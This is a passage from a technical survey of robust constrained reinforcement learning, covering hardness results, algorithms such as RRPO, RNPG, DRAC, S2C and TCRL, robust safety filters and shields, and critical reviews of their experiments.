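Each clause has one constraint, whose cost is lower when the agent's choice satisfies that clause. The costs make Nature's worst choice for each constraint to send the agent to the matching clause. A stationary policy cannot depend on which clause the agent came from, so it must choose in the same way each time the agent reaches a given variable. If some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause, the agent can follow it and meet every constraint. Otherwise, every policy breaks at least one constraint. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold is about 8.18 and at least one cost must exceed it by 0.37 or more when no such assignment exists, so relaxing all the limits by 0.3 would not make the problem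 easier.

This construction has two limitations that matter in practice. It needs one constraint for each clause in the puzzle, so it does not show that problems with a single constraint are hard. It also depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that remembered its clause could choose an answer that satisfied that clause, and would meet every constraint even if the puzzle had no solution.

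Gradient descent works if every state is a possible starting state and either of two conditions holds. The first is that each policy has a unique worst-case transition model. The second is that whenever several models are equally bad for a policy, one of them gives the highest expected cost for every action in every state. Constrained MDPs satisfy the first condition because they have only one transition model, and unconstrained robust MDPs with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets satisfy the second. Gradient methods can therefore solve a problem from each research line, but combining the two problems can break both conditions. It is still an open question whether gradient descent always succeeds on unconstrained problems with $s$-rectangular sets.

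### Which guarantees remain

Three other methods from 2025 have published guarantees. One is by Ma and colleagues, and the other two are in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) and *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025). These results and the 2022 result by Wang and colleagues do not appear to use the withdrawn theorem, but all of them are weaker than the original claim.

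| Work | Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Robust primal-dual | A policy that meets the constraint, but may be only a stationary point |
| Ma and colleagues | RRPO | Near-optimal reward and near-feasibility, up to an error that grows with the uncertainty set |
| Ganguly and colleagues | RNPG | Near-optimal reward and no violation, under three strong assumptions |
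| Ganguly and Ghosh | RCVI | Near-feasibility, and at least nearly the reward of any policy that meets the requirement on every run |

#### An error that grows with the uncertainty

Ma and colleagues designed rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO) to avoid multipliers. Like CRPO, it takes a step to repair a constraint whenever the policy breaks one by more than a small tolerance, but it judges every constraint by its worst case. It also keeps a floor under the reward, equal to the reward of the last policy it accepted. If the reward falls too far below the floor, the algorithm takes a step to raise it. If everything is in order, it saves the policy and resets the floor. (The published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in this last case, so a working version presumably also takes a reward step.)

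After $T$ rounds, the shortfall in worst-case reward and the largest constraint violation are both at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}+c$, where $c$ is the largest total variation distance between two models' predictions for the same state and action. In the charging example, $c$ is 0.5. More training reduces only the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term. The first version of the paper left out $c$, and the mistake was found in a public review discussion. Ma and colleagues thank Ghosh and Kitamura, who later co-wrote the 2026 hardness paper, for comments that helped them correct it.

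The extra term explains why the guarantee doesn't contradict the hardness results. In the 3-SAT construction, Nature can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so $c$ is 1, its largest possible value. But the term also makes the guarantee much less informative. If all the models are within $c$ of each other, a policy trained on one of them loses at most an amount proportional to $c$ under the others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary CRPO, which ignores the uncertainty, should therefore have the same kind of bound.

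The case for RRPO over CRPO is thus mainly experimental. In a small grid world, CRPO learned the shortest path, which was unsafe when the ground became slippery, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, both methods reached the goal under normal gravity. When gravity was 20% stronger, RRPO had a much lower cost.

#### A fast rate under strong assumptions

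Ganguly and colleagues removed the repeated guessing from the epigraph method. Their robust natural policy gradient (RNPG) minimises

$$\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n\big)\Big\},$$

where $J_0$ is the worst-case objective cost and $J_n$ is the worst-case cost for constraint $n$, with threshold $b_n$. Dividing the objective by a large $\lambda$ makes any serious violation the larger term, so the algorithm works on the violation first. Once the policy meets the constraints, the algorithm turns to the objective. The guarantee is a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with no violation, after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in the withdrawn claim.

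Their proof outline replaces the withdrawn theorem with three assumptions. The first is that the optimal policy meets every constraint with some known slack. In many problems, this can be true only if the constraints make no difference. If the optimal policy has slack, it remains safe after any small change, so no small change can improve its objective. For rectangular sets where every state is a possible starting state, every local minimum of the unconstrained problem is global, so the policy must be optimal even without the constraints. The charging robot's best policy has no slack, and neither does the best policy in the tempting problems that Liu and colleagues studied. When the assumption fails, the same argument still holds if the comparison is with the best policy that keeps the required margin. Ganguly and colleagues also prove a version without the slack assumption. It allows a violation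 of up to $\varepsilon$ and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds.

Both versions also assume that one policy is optimal for the combined objective from every starting state, which is generally not true of constrained problems. The remaining assumption limits how far the models can differ. If the simulator gives a transition probability $p_0$, every other model must give it a probability below $p_0/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, no model may raise any transition probability by more than about 1% of its value. This excludes the 3-SAT construction, which requires Nature to be able to make any one of several clauses certain.

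RNPG did well in experiments that did not enforce these assumptions. In a river-swimming task with six states, it found a policy that met the constraint in about 49 seconds, while the epigraph algorithm ran for about 191 seconds at $\gamma=0.9$ without finding one. In the 2024 experiments, however, the epigraph algorithm found safe policies with low cost on randomly generated problems, including some where a Lagrangian method failed, so it can be a useful heuristic even without its guarantee.

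#### Memory and a weaker standard

All of these algorithms search for policies that depend only on the current state. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that such policies can be suboptimal in a robust constrained MDP even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The charging robot illustrates this, since remembering one coin flip raised its reward from 1.700 to 1.727. A robot can also use memory to track its progress towards the requirement, so that near the end of a run it can keep working if it has charged enough and try to dock if it hasn't.

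When the agent has memory, it matters whether the adversary does too. A static adversary picks one model before the run, while a dynamic adversary can pick a new one at each step based on the full history. For an unconstrained robust MDP with a rectangular set, the best worst-case value is the same against both. Ganguly and Ghosh give an example of a constrained policy that exactly meets its requirement against a static adversary but violates it against a dynamic one. They plan for the dynamic adversary, so their guarantee also holds if the real environment is any one fixed model in the set.

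Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), adds the amount still needed to the state, much like the remaining cost budget in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. It then plans backwards from the end of the episode, using samples from a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it needs about

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

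samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about a billion samples.

The final policy falls short of the requirement by at most $\varepsilon$ in the worst case. However, its reward is guaranteed only relative to policies that meet the requirement on every possible run, not just on average. Ganguly and Ghosh chose this benchmark because the true optimum is hard to compute. The best reward among these policies may be much lower than the true optimum, and sometimes no such policy exists. For example, the charging robot's docking attempts can all fail by bad luck, so no policy can guarantee any charging on every run, and there is no policy to compare the reward with.

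## Training one policy against both kinds of adversary

The hardness results for robust constrained MDPs concern limits on expected total cost. A constraint that must hold at every step is stricter, but it is easier to combine with worst-case optimization. Whether a state is safe then depends only on what can happen from that state onward, so dynamic programming works again. Li and colleagues used this to train one policy against both a performance adversary and a safety adversary.

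### A game about staying safe

They start from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the safety game from control theory. It uses a margin $h(x)$, which measures how far state $x$ is from breaking the constraint and is negative in states that break it. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from $x$ under the best control and the worst disturbance. Because this is a minimum rather than a sum, a run with a margin of 1 on a thousand steps and −0.1 on one step has a safety value of −0.1. If $V(x)$ is zero or more, some policy can keep the system safe forever, and the states where this holds make up the robust invariant set.

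Suppose the state is a single number $x$, and the next state is $2x+u+a$. The controller chooses $u$ between −1 and 1, the disturbance $a$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and $x$ must stay between −2 and 2. The margin is $2-|x|$.

From a positive $x$, the strongest push back towards zero is $u=-1$. Without a disturbance, the next state is $2x-1$, which is no larger than $x$ only if $x$ is at most 1. The invariant set therefore runs from −1 to 1. The worst disturbance adds 0.5, so the next state is $2x-0.5$, which is no larger than $x$ only if $x$ is at most 0.5. The robust invariant set is half as wide, from −0.5 to 0.5.

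The state 0.8 is in the first set but not in the second. The table shows what happens from there under the best control.

| Step | No disturbance | Worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.9 |

At the start, the margin is a comfortable 1.2, but the disturbance can already force a violation.

The safety value satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation, called the Isaacs equation. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

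$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u\min_a V(x')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The order of the maximum and minimum lets the disturbance react to the control. A planner can start with $V=h$ and apply the equation repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. In the example, the states that still appear safe shrink from $|x|\le 2$ to 1.25, 0.875 and 0.6875, and eventually to 0.5. The state 0.8 drops out in the third round, which matches the violation at step 3.

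This equation also has false solutions. A value of −100 everywhere satisfies it, for example, if no margin is below −100. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(x)+\gamma_h\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u\min_a V(x')\Big\}.$$

It has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution. But $\gamma_h$ has to be close to 1. If the run from 0.8 ends at its first violation, the discounted value of that state is about −0.43 with $\gamma_h=0.9$. With $\gamma_h=0.5$ the value is 0.75, which would wrongly mark the state as safe.

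According to *MADR* (2025), a paper on learning safety values with neural networks, planners can compute exact values on a grid of states, but not in high dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension, a cart-pole with four state variables needs 10,000 points, while a walking robot with 36 state variables needs $10^{36}$.

### Seeking reward inside the safe set

The method by Li and colleagues, dual policy iteration, improves two policies together. A safety policy cares only about the safety value, and a task policy seeks reward where it is safe to do so. Each round has four steps:

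1. Calculate the worst-case safety value of the current safety policy.
2. In every state, switch the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value. Steps 1 and 2 can repeat several times before the round continues.
3. Calculate the worst-case return of the current task policy.
4. Inside the safety policy's robust invariant set, change the task policy to increase its worst-case return, using only actions that keep the system in the set under every disturbance. Outside the set, copy the safety policy.

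The copying makes sense because the worst disturbance will eventually cause a violation from any state outside the largest possible set. Li and colleagues consider it pointless to pursue reward there, so the task policy tries to limit the violation and return to safety.

The task policy's freedom inside the robust invariant set depends on the size of the disturbance. In the example, the policy has no freedom because the disturbance alone can spread the next state across the whole set, so the only safe action is $u=-2x$. If the largest disturbance is 0.25 instead, the set widens to $|x|\le 0.75$, and at $x=0.4$ any $u$ from −1 to −0.3 is safe. A task policy with a reward that increases with $u$ would then choose −0.3.

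This arrangement avoids the conflict between two worst cases that makes the Lagrangian method fail. The disturbance that most reduces performance may still differ from the one that most threatens safety, but neither can push the system out of the set. The task inside the set is an ordinary robust problem with fewer actions and no separate constraint.

The convergence proof uses the same separation. Updates to the safety policy never lower its safety values, which cannot exceed the best possible values, so they converge. The robust invariant set therefore never shrinks during training. The task policy keeps every action it was allowed and may gain new ones, so its worst-case return also improves. Once the set stops growing, the remaining updates are standard policy iteration for a zero-sum game.

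Li and colleagues prove that the safety policy never needs to randomise, because its value depends only on the worst run. The task policy may need to randomise, like the robot that steered left or right at random to dodge an obstacle.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and dynamics with no randomness beyond the choices of the two policies and the disturbance. The framework could include chance by letting the adversary choose the outcome, but a one-in-a-million accident would then count as certain.

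### The neural version

Dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) replaces these exact calculations with neural networks. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. The two adversaries are also networks, and the safety adversary learns to lower the safety value. While the agent collects experience, the algorithm chooses between the two adversaries at random.

The task policy learns to maximise

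$$Q(x,u,a_1)+\lambda(x)\,Q_h(x,u,a_2),$$

where $Q$ is the predicted return, $Q_h$ is the predicted safety value, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the disturbances from the performance and safety adversaries. The multiplier $\lambda(x)$ comes from a further network. A limit on expected total cost needs only one multiplier, but DRAC has to satisfy a separate constraint in every state.

Inside the current robust invariant set, the multiplier adjusts as in the Lagrangian method. Outside the set, training pushes it towards a preset maximum, so the safety term dominates. This approximates the copying in step 4.

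### Three tasks under three conditions

Li and colleagues tested DRAC on three simulated tasks:

- **CartPole:** a cart has to reach a target quickly while keeping its pole within 0.2 radians of vertical. The disturbance pushes the cart, with half the range of the agent's control.
- **RacingCar:** a car has to follow a curve without crossing the boundaries on either side. The disturbance has a quarter of the range of the car's controls.
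- **Walker2D:** a two-legged walker has to travel far with little effort, keeping its torso nearly upright and at a height between 1.0 and 1.8. The disturbance pushes its torso and feet.

The experiments compared DRAC with five other methods, using five random seeds for each. Episodes continued after a violation, so an agent could not learn to be safe just to keep an episode from ending early. The table shows which methods reliably met the constraints.

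| Method | No adversary | Safety adversary | Performance adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a bonus for safety | No | No | No |
| The same, trained against a performance adversary | No | No | No |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | Yes | No | No |
| RAC, which learns an invariant set without disturbances | Yes | No | No |
| SAC-RIS, which is DRAC without the performance adversary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
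| DRAC | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second method, a version of robust adversarial reinforcement learning, violated the constraints heavily despite the bonus, even when nothing disturbed it. RAC failed under attack for the same reason that a controller using the wider set in the example would fail from 0.8.

SAC-RIS stayed safe against a performance adversary even though it was never trained against one. The theory predicts this, since a robust invariant set protects against every disturbance within the bound, whatever its purpose. Training against the performance adversary was still worthwhile, because DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS.

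DRAC also earned more reward than RAC and the Lagrangian method when there was no adversary. Without disturbances, any policy that is safe for DRAC is also safe for RAC, so RAC's best policy must earn at least as much as DRAC's. DRAC's objective therefore cannot explain its lead over RAC. RAC must have stopped short of its optimum, and training against disturbances may have helped DRAC get closer to its own.

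### What DRAC's own adversaries could miss

Both test adversaries came from DRAC's training, so they had not adapted to the other methods, but most of those methods still failed. DRAC's success is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished task policy.

A more specific problem is that the safety adversary trains against the safety policy and observes the state but not the task policy's action. Suppose $x=0$ in the example with disturbances up to 0.25. The safety policy chooses $u=0$, so pushing left and pushing right are equally bad, and the adversary may learn to push right. If the task policy chooses $u=-0.7$, pushing right moves the system to −0.45, which is safe. Pushing left would move it to −0.95, outside the robust invariant set, and the worst disturbance could then force a violation within three more steps. DRAC uses the same adversary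 to check the task policy's actions during training, so both training and testing could miss the problem.

Errors in the learned safety value can also be serious. If a network puts the edge of the robust invariant set at 0.55 instead of 0.5, it classifies 0.55 as safe, but the worst disturbance moves the state from there to 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and then 2.1, a violation within five steps. The convergence theorem applies to exact values, and DRAC has no procedure for certifying the values it learns.

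As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the DRAC results. Related work on learning from safety games has continued, mostly with a different design.

### Attackers that respond to the action

In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) had already trained a safety controller together with a disturbance meant to make it fail. The controller, which is not trained to earn task reward, becomes part of a shield, called a safety filter, around any task policy. The filter lets an action through only if a simulated run shows that the safety controller could keep the system safe afterwards. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to walking robots. Their filter continually simulates attacks while the robot operates, and they kept a leaderboard of the most effective controllers and attackers during training.

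*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that two policies trained against each other can oscillate as each keeps adapting to the other. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the disturbance learn faster than the controller, so that the disturbance stays close to its best response to the controller. They also adjust the safety value's updates to account for how both players will react. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but not that it converges from an arbitrary start.

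In a pendulum tournament, the *MAGICS* controller beat three learned disturbances in 67% to 79% of games, compared with 53% to 60% for a controller trained with equal learning speeds and ordinary updates. Changing only the learning speeds lowered the win rate to between 36% and 41%. When the researchers repeated the tournament with SAC as the learning algorithm, *MAGICS* led the ordinary controller by at most about 5 percentage points.

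Oh and colleagues address the blind spot in DRAC's adversary. Their disturbance network sees the proposed action as well as the state, and it trains against controllers saved from many training runs. They also change when the filter intervenes. A switching filter takes over only when the next state would be unsafe, which leaves no room for errors in the learned value. Their filter requires

$$\min_a Q_h(x,u,a)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

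where $\beta$ limits how much of the safety value one action may use up. With $\beta(V)=0.8V$, a value of 0.5 may fall to 0.4 in one step and to 0.32 in the next. A switching filter would let it fall from 0.5 to 0.01 at once, where an error of 0.02 could already mean failure. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the task policy wanted.

On a pendulum problem small enough to solve exactly, the learned safe set almost matched the true one. The next test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary could push anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter.

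Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The adversary in this test was also the disturbance network the new filter used to predict attacks, so the filter had an unusually good model of its opponent. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the exact guarantees do not carry over to a learned value. They suggest checking it afterwards, either statistically or by simulating attacks while the robot runs.

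### Safety first, or both together

Li and colleagues advise against fully learning the safety value before training the task policy. That order works when a table can list every state, but neural networks would learn the safety and task values from different data. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained a robust safety filter first, then kept it in place while the task policy learned so that the policy could adapt to the filter's corrections.

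Wu and colleagues tested the method, S2C, in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field first, and it loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The table shows the percentage of games each method won, followed by the percentage it completed without a safety violation. For the last column, they added S2C's filter to agents that had trained without it.

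| Training method | As trained: won, safe | Filter added afterwards: won, safe |
|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5, 90.0 | Already included |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0, 84.2 | 51.3, 87.6 |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8, 75.9 | 53.5, 89.2 |
| CPO | 37.6, 65.3 | 40.5, 84.3 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 37.2, 69.1 | 44.6, 91.5 |

Adding the filter afterwards made all four agents safer but did not help them win much more often. Wu and colleagues explain that these agents kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, the filter lowered the first comparison agent's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it safer.

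Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter gives opponents nothing to exploit, as long as both players stick to safe actions. Their learned filter was imperfect, since S2C still broke a rule in 10% of games. The mismatch Li and colleagues warned about may explain some of these violations, but the experiments did not test this.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* is closer to DRAC in that it aims to train one policy to maximise worst-case reward within the robust invariant set. It drops the multiplier and combines safety and reward into a single value. Apart from a discounting term, an action's value is the smaller of the return it leads to and its safety value. An action with a return of 50 and a safety value of −2 therefore has a value of −2, and a higher return would not raise it.

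For this to work, the safety values of safe actions have to be large enough not to hide differences in reward. The paper multiplies the safety margin by a constant $K$ and proves that a sufficient size is

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest safety value that any of the relevant safe policies has inside the set, before scaling. With $\gamma=0.99$, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $K^*$ is 1,010. Multiplying by such a large number can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the researchers set $K$ by trial and error.

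Unlike the proof for dual policy iteration, this proof covers random dynamics, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that every action that might leave the safe set has a clearly negative safety value under some disturbance. The proof needs this because the safety value averages over possible next states, so a 99% chance of a value of 1 can outweigh a 1% chance of −1. The second is that learning settles near values that already identify the safe actions correctly.

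The neural version, JointSAC, had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode on each of 11 simulated tasks with an adversary. Each average came from 1,500 test episodes across five training runs. JointSAC earned more reward than a switching safety filter on ten of the tasks. On speed-limited Walker2d, it earned 2,057 with a cost of 0.02, while the filter earned 576 with a cost of 0.21. Lagrangian methods sometimes earned more than JointSAC, but usually with more violations.

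These results support training for reward and safety together, but the comparison did not include a filter like S2C's that stays in place while the task policy learns. It also left out DRAC, so it is unclear whether the single merged value works better than DRAC's multiplier network.

### Robots that people pulled and chased

Li and colleagues tested DRAC only in simulation, but several related methods have run on real four-legged robots. In a demonstration of *MAGICS*, a person pulled a robot from different directions. The robot had trained in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons, but it stayed up for the full 25 seconds against pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. A robot trained with the earlier ISAACS method fell under a weaker pull, though the comparison was not controlled because the person did not apply identical forces to the two robots. The pulls also exceeded the bound used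 in training, so even an exact solution of the training game would not have guaranteed safety.

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tested a robust safety filter on a robot with several different controllers, among obstacles and terrain it had not encountered. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) also required a robot to stay safe after reaching its target. In simulation, the robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a learned adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons, and the filter succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives. On hardware, the robot also crossed the gap and landed safely.

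Wu and colleagues ran the most direct hardware test of safety against an uncooperative opponent. Their robot played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials in each role. With S2C, the robot broke no rules in eight trials as the attacker and nine as the defender, and it achieved its goal in seven trials in each role. With CPO, it broke a rule in every trial as the attacker. As the defender it broke none, but it never stopped the person from scoring.

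With only ten trials per role, some of the differences could be due to chance. The agent trained with episodes that ended at a violation was safe in six trials as the attacker and eight as the defender, not far behind S2C. However, the person moved faster on average against S2C than against any other method, so S2C probably faced the harder test.

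## Other ways to protect a constraint under disturbance

An agent trained against an opponent learns to resist only the attacks that the opponent finds. Most other defences estimate or bound the worst case directly. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* introduced the first two in 2020, both Lagrangian heuristics. Later methods have more theoretical support, but they cover different disturbances and offer different kinds of guarantees.

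### Attacks that build up over time

The attacks that Liu and colleagues used on constrained agents could change the false reading completely from one step to the next. *TCRL* deals with attacks that build up gradually, much as a faulty position sensor drifts. If $p_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

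and must also keep $p_t$ within the usual perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The second formula lets the attacker make bigger jumps the longer the attack lasts.

In principle, these rules make the attacker weaker, because an ordinary attacker could choose any of the same gradual attacks. They also stop restricting the attacker once its limit reaches $2\epsilon$, because no jump can be larger than that. An attacker at full strength raises its limit by $\alpha\epsilon$ at every step, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit reaches $2\epsilon$ within 20 steps.

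The defence starts from PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and adds an estimate of worst-case cost, which takes two steps:

1. For each state $s$, calculate bounds on the policy's output over every observation within the budget. This gives a set $\Omega(s)$ that contains all the actions an attacker could cause.
2. Train a network to predict cost as if the attacker always caused the worst of these actions:

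$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

If false readings could make a car steer anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the expected future cost is 2 at the intended 0.3 but 5 at 0.5, the estimate uses 5. The multiplier then responds to this worst-case estimate. The method does not need to train a separate attacker to cause the cost.

For a fixed policy, this equation has exactly one solution, which is the highest expected cost that an attack within the budget can cause. The equation does not limit how much the attack can change between steps, so the result covers sudden attacks as well as gradual ones. It does not cover the errors of a learned network. The published training formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would estimate the best case, but this is probably a misprint.

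The method also limits how strongly rewards at nearby steps correlate and how quickly the reward distribution changes, so that an attacker can learn less from past rewards. The experiments did not test whether this works, because the attackers used the agent's value estimates instead of its past rewards. Removing the two limits mainly lowered the agent's reward. Removing the worst-case cost estimate raised the cost under the gradual attack on all four tasks, for example from 0.2 to 20.5 on Car-Run.

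The table shows the average cost per episode, first under a cost-raising attack and then under a gradual attack meant to both lower reward and raise cost.

| Task | Standard | Trained against cost-raising attack | *TCRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4, 75.4 | 8.6, 25.3 | 15.6, 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6, 241.5 | 4.6, 29.3 | 6.6, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6, 2.7 | 2.7, 2.8 | 7.6, 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282.0, 30.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |

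Each defended agent did best against the kind of attack used in its training. On all four tasks, the older adversarial training had the lower cost under the cost-raising attack, and the new method had the lower cost under the gradual attack. Without an attack, the new method had no cost but earned 7% to 17% less reward than the standard agent.

The gradual attack also did far less harm to the standard agent on Car-Run than the simpler cost-raising attack did. It even increased the agent's reward from 760 to 900. A better gradual attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

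### Replacing the worst case with a weighted sum

Searching for the worst case at every update is slow. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a calculation that sorts a few numbers and adds them up. The calculation uses a fuzzy measure, which gives every set of disturbance levels a weight between 0 and 1. The full set has a weight of 1, and adding a level to a set never lowers its weight. Unlike a probability, the weight of a set doesn't have to equal the sum of its levels' weights.

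Consider two levels of noise. The next state is worth 10 under weak noise and 4 under strong noise, and the two levels have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The Choquet integral, a kind of average for fuzzy measures, starts from the lowest value and adds each increase multiplied by the weight of the levels that reach it:

$$4\times 1+(10-4)\times 0.5=7.$$

A worst-case search gives the same answer. Suppose weak noise has a probability of at least 0.5 and strong noise a probability of at least 0.3. The worst case assigns the remaining 0.2 to the worse level, here strong noise, so each level has a probability of 0.5 and the expected value is 7. The two answers are equal whenever the fuzzy measure is convex, which here means that the separate weights add up to no more than 1.

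Wan and colleagues put this integral into the Bellman equation, with a mirror-image version for cost. They prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to a robust constrained MDP if the uncertainty set contains every distribution that the fuzzy measure permits, and if those distributions include the worst model for reward and the worst model for cost. Both worst models can change with the policy, so choosing a suitable measure may require much of the search that the method is meant to avoid. Even when the two problems are equivalent, any duality gap remains, and the algorithm still relies on a Lagrange multiplier.

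The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem. It adds Gaussian noise to the state at ten strengths, takes five samples at each, and averages the estimated values at each strength. A network then assigns the ten weights $g_1,\dots,g_{10}$, and a parameter $\kappa$ sets how much the levels reinforce one another. It must solve

$$\prod_{k}(1+\kappa g_k)=1+\kappa.$$

The network's last layer is a softmax, so the weights add up to 1. The only solution above −1 is then $\kappa = 0$, which makes the fuzzy measure an ordinary probability distribution and the integral a weighted average over noise levels, with no weight left over for the worst one. The algorithm also keeps each weight at least 0.0001 away from 0 and 1, but this makes almost no difference. If the code follows this description, it trains on noise-averaged values, and the equivalence theorem does not apply to it.

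Experiments suggest that noise-averaged training still helps. Wan and colleagues added it to three constrained algorithms and tested them on four cart-pole and drone tasks, with disturbances to the sensors, the actions or the physics. Across 36 comparisons with the original algorithms, the rate of constraint violations fell in 29, stayed the same in five and rose in two. The return rose in 31.

Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and some of the improved agents were still very unsafe. For example, in a drone-tracking task with disturbed actions, the violation rate of PPO with a multiplier fell from 0.81 to 0.64. The new agents had a higher return than RAMU, an earlier robust method, in 83.3% of cases, but a lower violation rate in only 52.8%. All the disturbances were random noise or a fixed pulse, so the results do not show how the agents would perform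 against a deliberate attacker.

### A shield built from a set of models

A shield needs a model to decide which actions are safe, and ordinary shields treat that model as exact. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead build a shield from a set of plausible models. The designer supplies a safety rule and the largest acceptable probability of breaking it. The rule can describe a sequence of events, such as in one grid world where an agent that hits a bomb must, with a probability of at least 0.99, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for another step.

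Building and using the shield takes four steps:

1. Sample every action in every state many times, and calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. Together, the intervals form the uncertainty set of a robust MDP.
2. Use robust dynamic programming to find $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as possible and Nature picks the worst model.
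3. Give the agent a risk budget equal to the acceptable probability.
4. At each step, allow a choice only if the agent can divide its budget among the possible next states so that each gets at least $\beta(s)$ and the worst-case average stays within the current budget.

Suppose an agent has a risk budget of 0.05. A shortcut leads either to a safe state with $\beta = 0$ or to a dangerous one with $\beta = 0.4$, and 10 of 100 samples led to the dangerous one. A shield that used the estimate of 0.10 would calculate a risk of 0.04 and allow the shortcut. The robust shield uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.176, which gives a risk of 0.070 and exceeds the budget. It must either block the shortcut or let the agent take it at most 71% of the time and a zero-risk action otherwise. If 1,000 of 10,000 samples had led to danger, the upper end would be 0.106 and the risk 0.042,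 so the robust shield would allow the shortcut every time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows satisfies the rule during and after training. If $\beta$ is exact, the shield also allows every policy that is safe under all the models. The agent maximises reward in the real environment, so only the safety rule needs a worst case. This avoids the conflict between two worst cases that makes robust constrained MDPs hard.

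In the experiments, all the intervals had to be correct at once with 95% confidence. The Pacman task has 4,624 states after removing details irrelevant to safety, such as the positions of the coins. If the possible transitions are unknown, each action needs an interval for every pair of states, or over 21 million intervals. With four or more actions, the chance that any given interval is wrong must therefore be less than one in a billion. Sampling every pair of state and action 20,000 times takes about 92 million samples per action. Collecting them means trying the dangerous actions too, so in practice it requires a simulator or old data.

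The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields that used the point estimates often violated the required threshold with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met the threshold, and their rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pacman, however, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield existed.

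The test evidence is thin, with 15 evaluation episodes and three training runs per setting. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 6%, above the 5% limit in ordinary Pacman. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the proof, which applies only while the environment stays as it was when the samples were taken.

### Learning the dynamics with an adversary present

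In the setting that Ganguly and colleagues study, the adversary takes its own actions, like the drivers who react to a merging car. The next state is $f(s,a,\bar a)$ plus random noise, where $a$ is the agent's action and $\bar a$ the adversary's. The function $f$ is unknown, but the reward and the constraint function are known. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, repeats three steps:

1. Fit a model of $f$ to all the data so far, along with a range of plausible errors.
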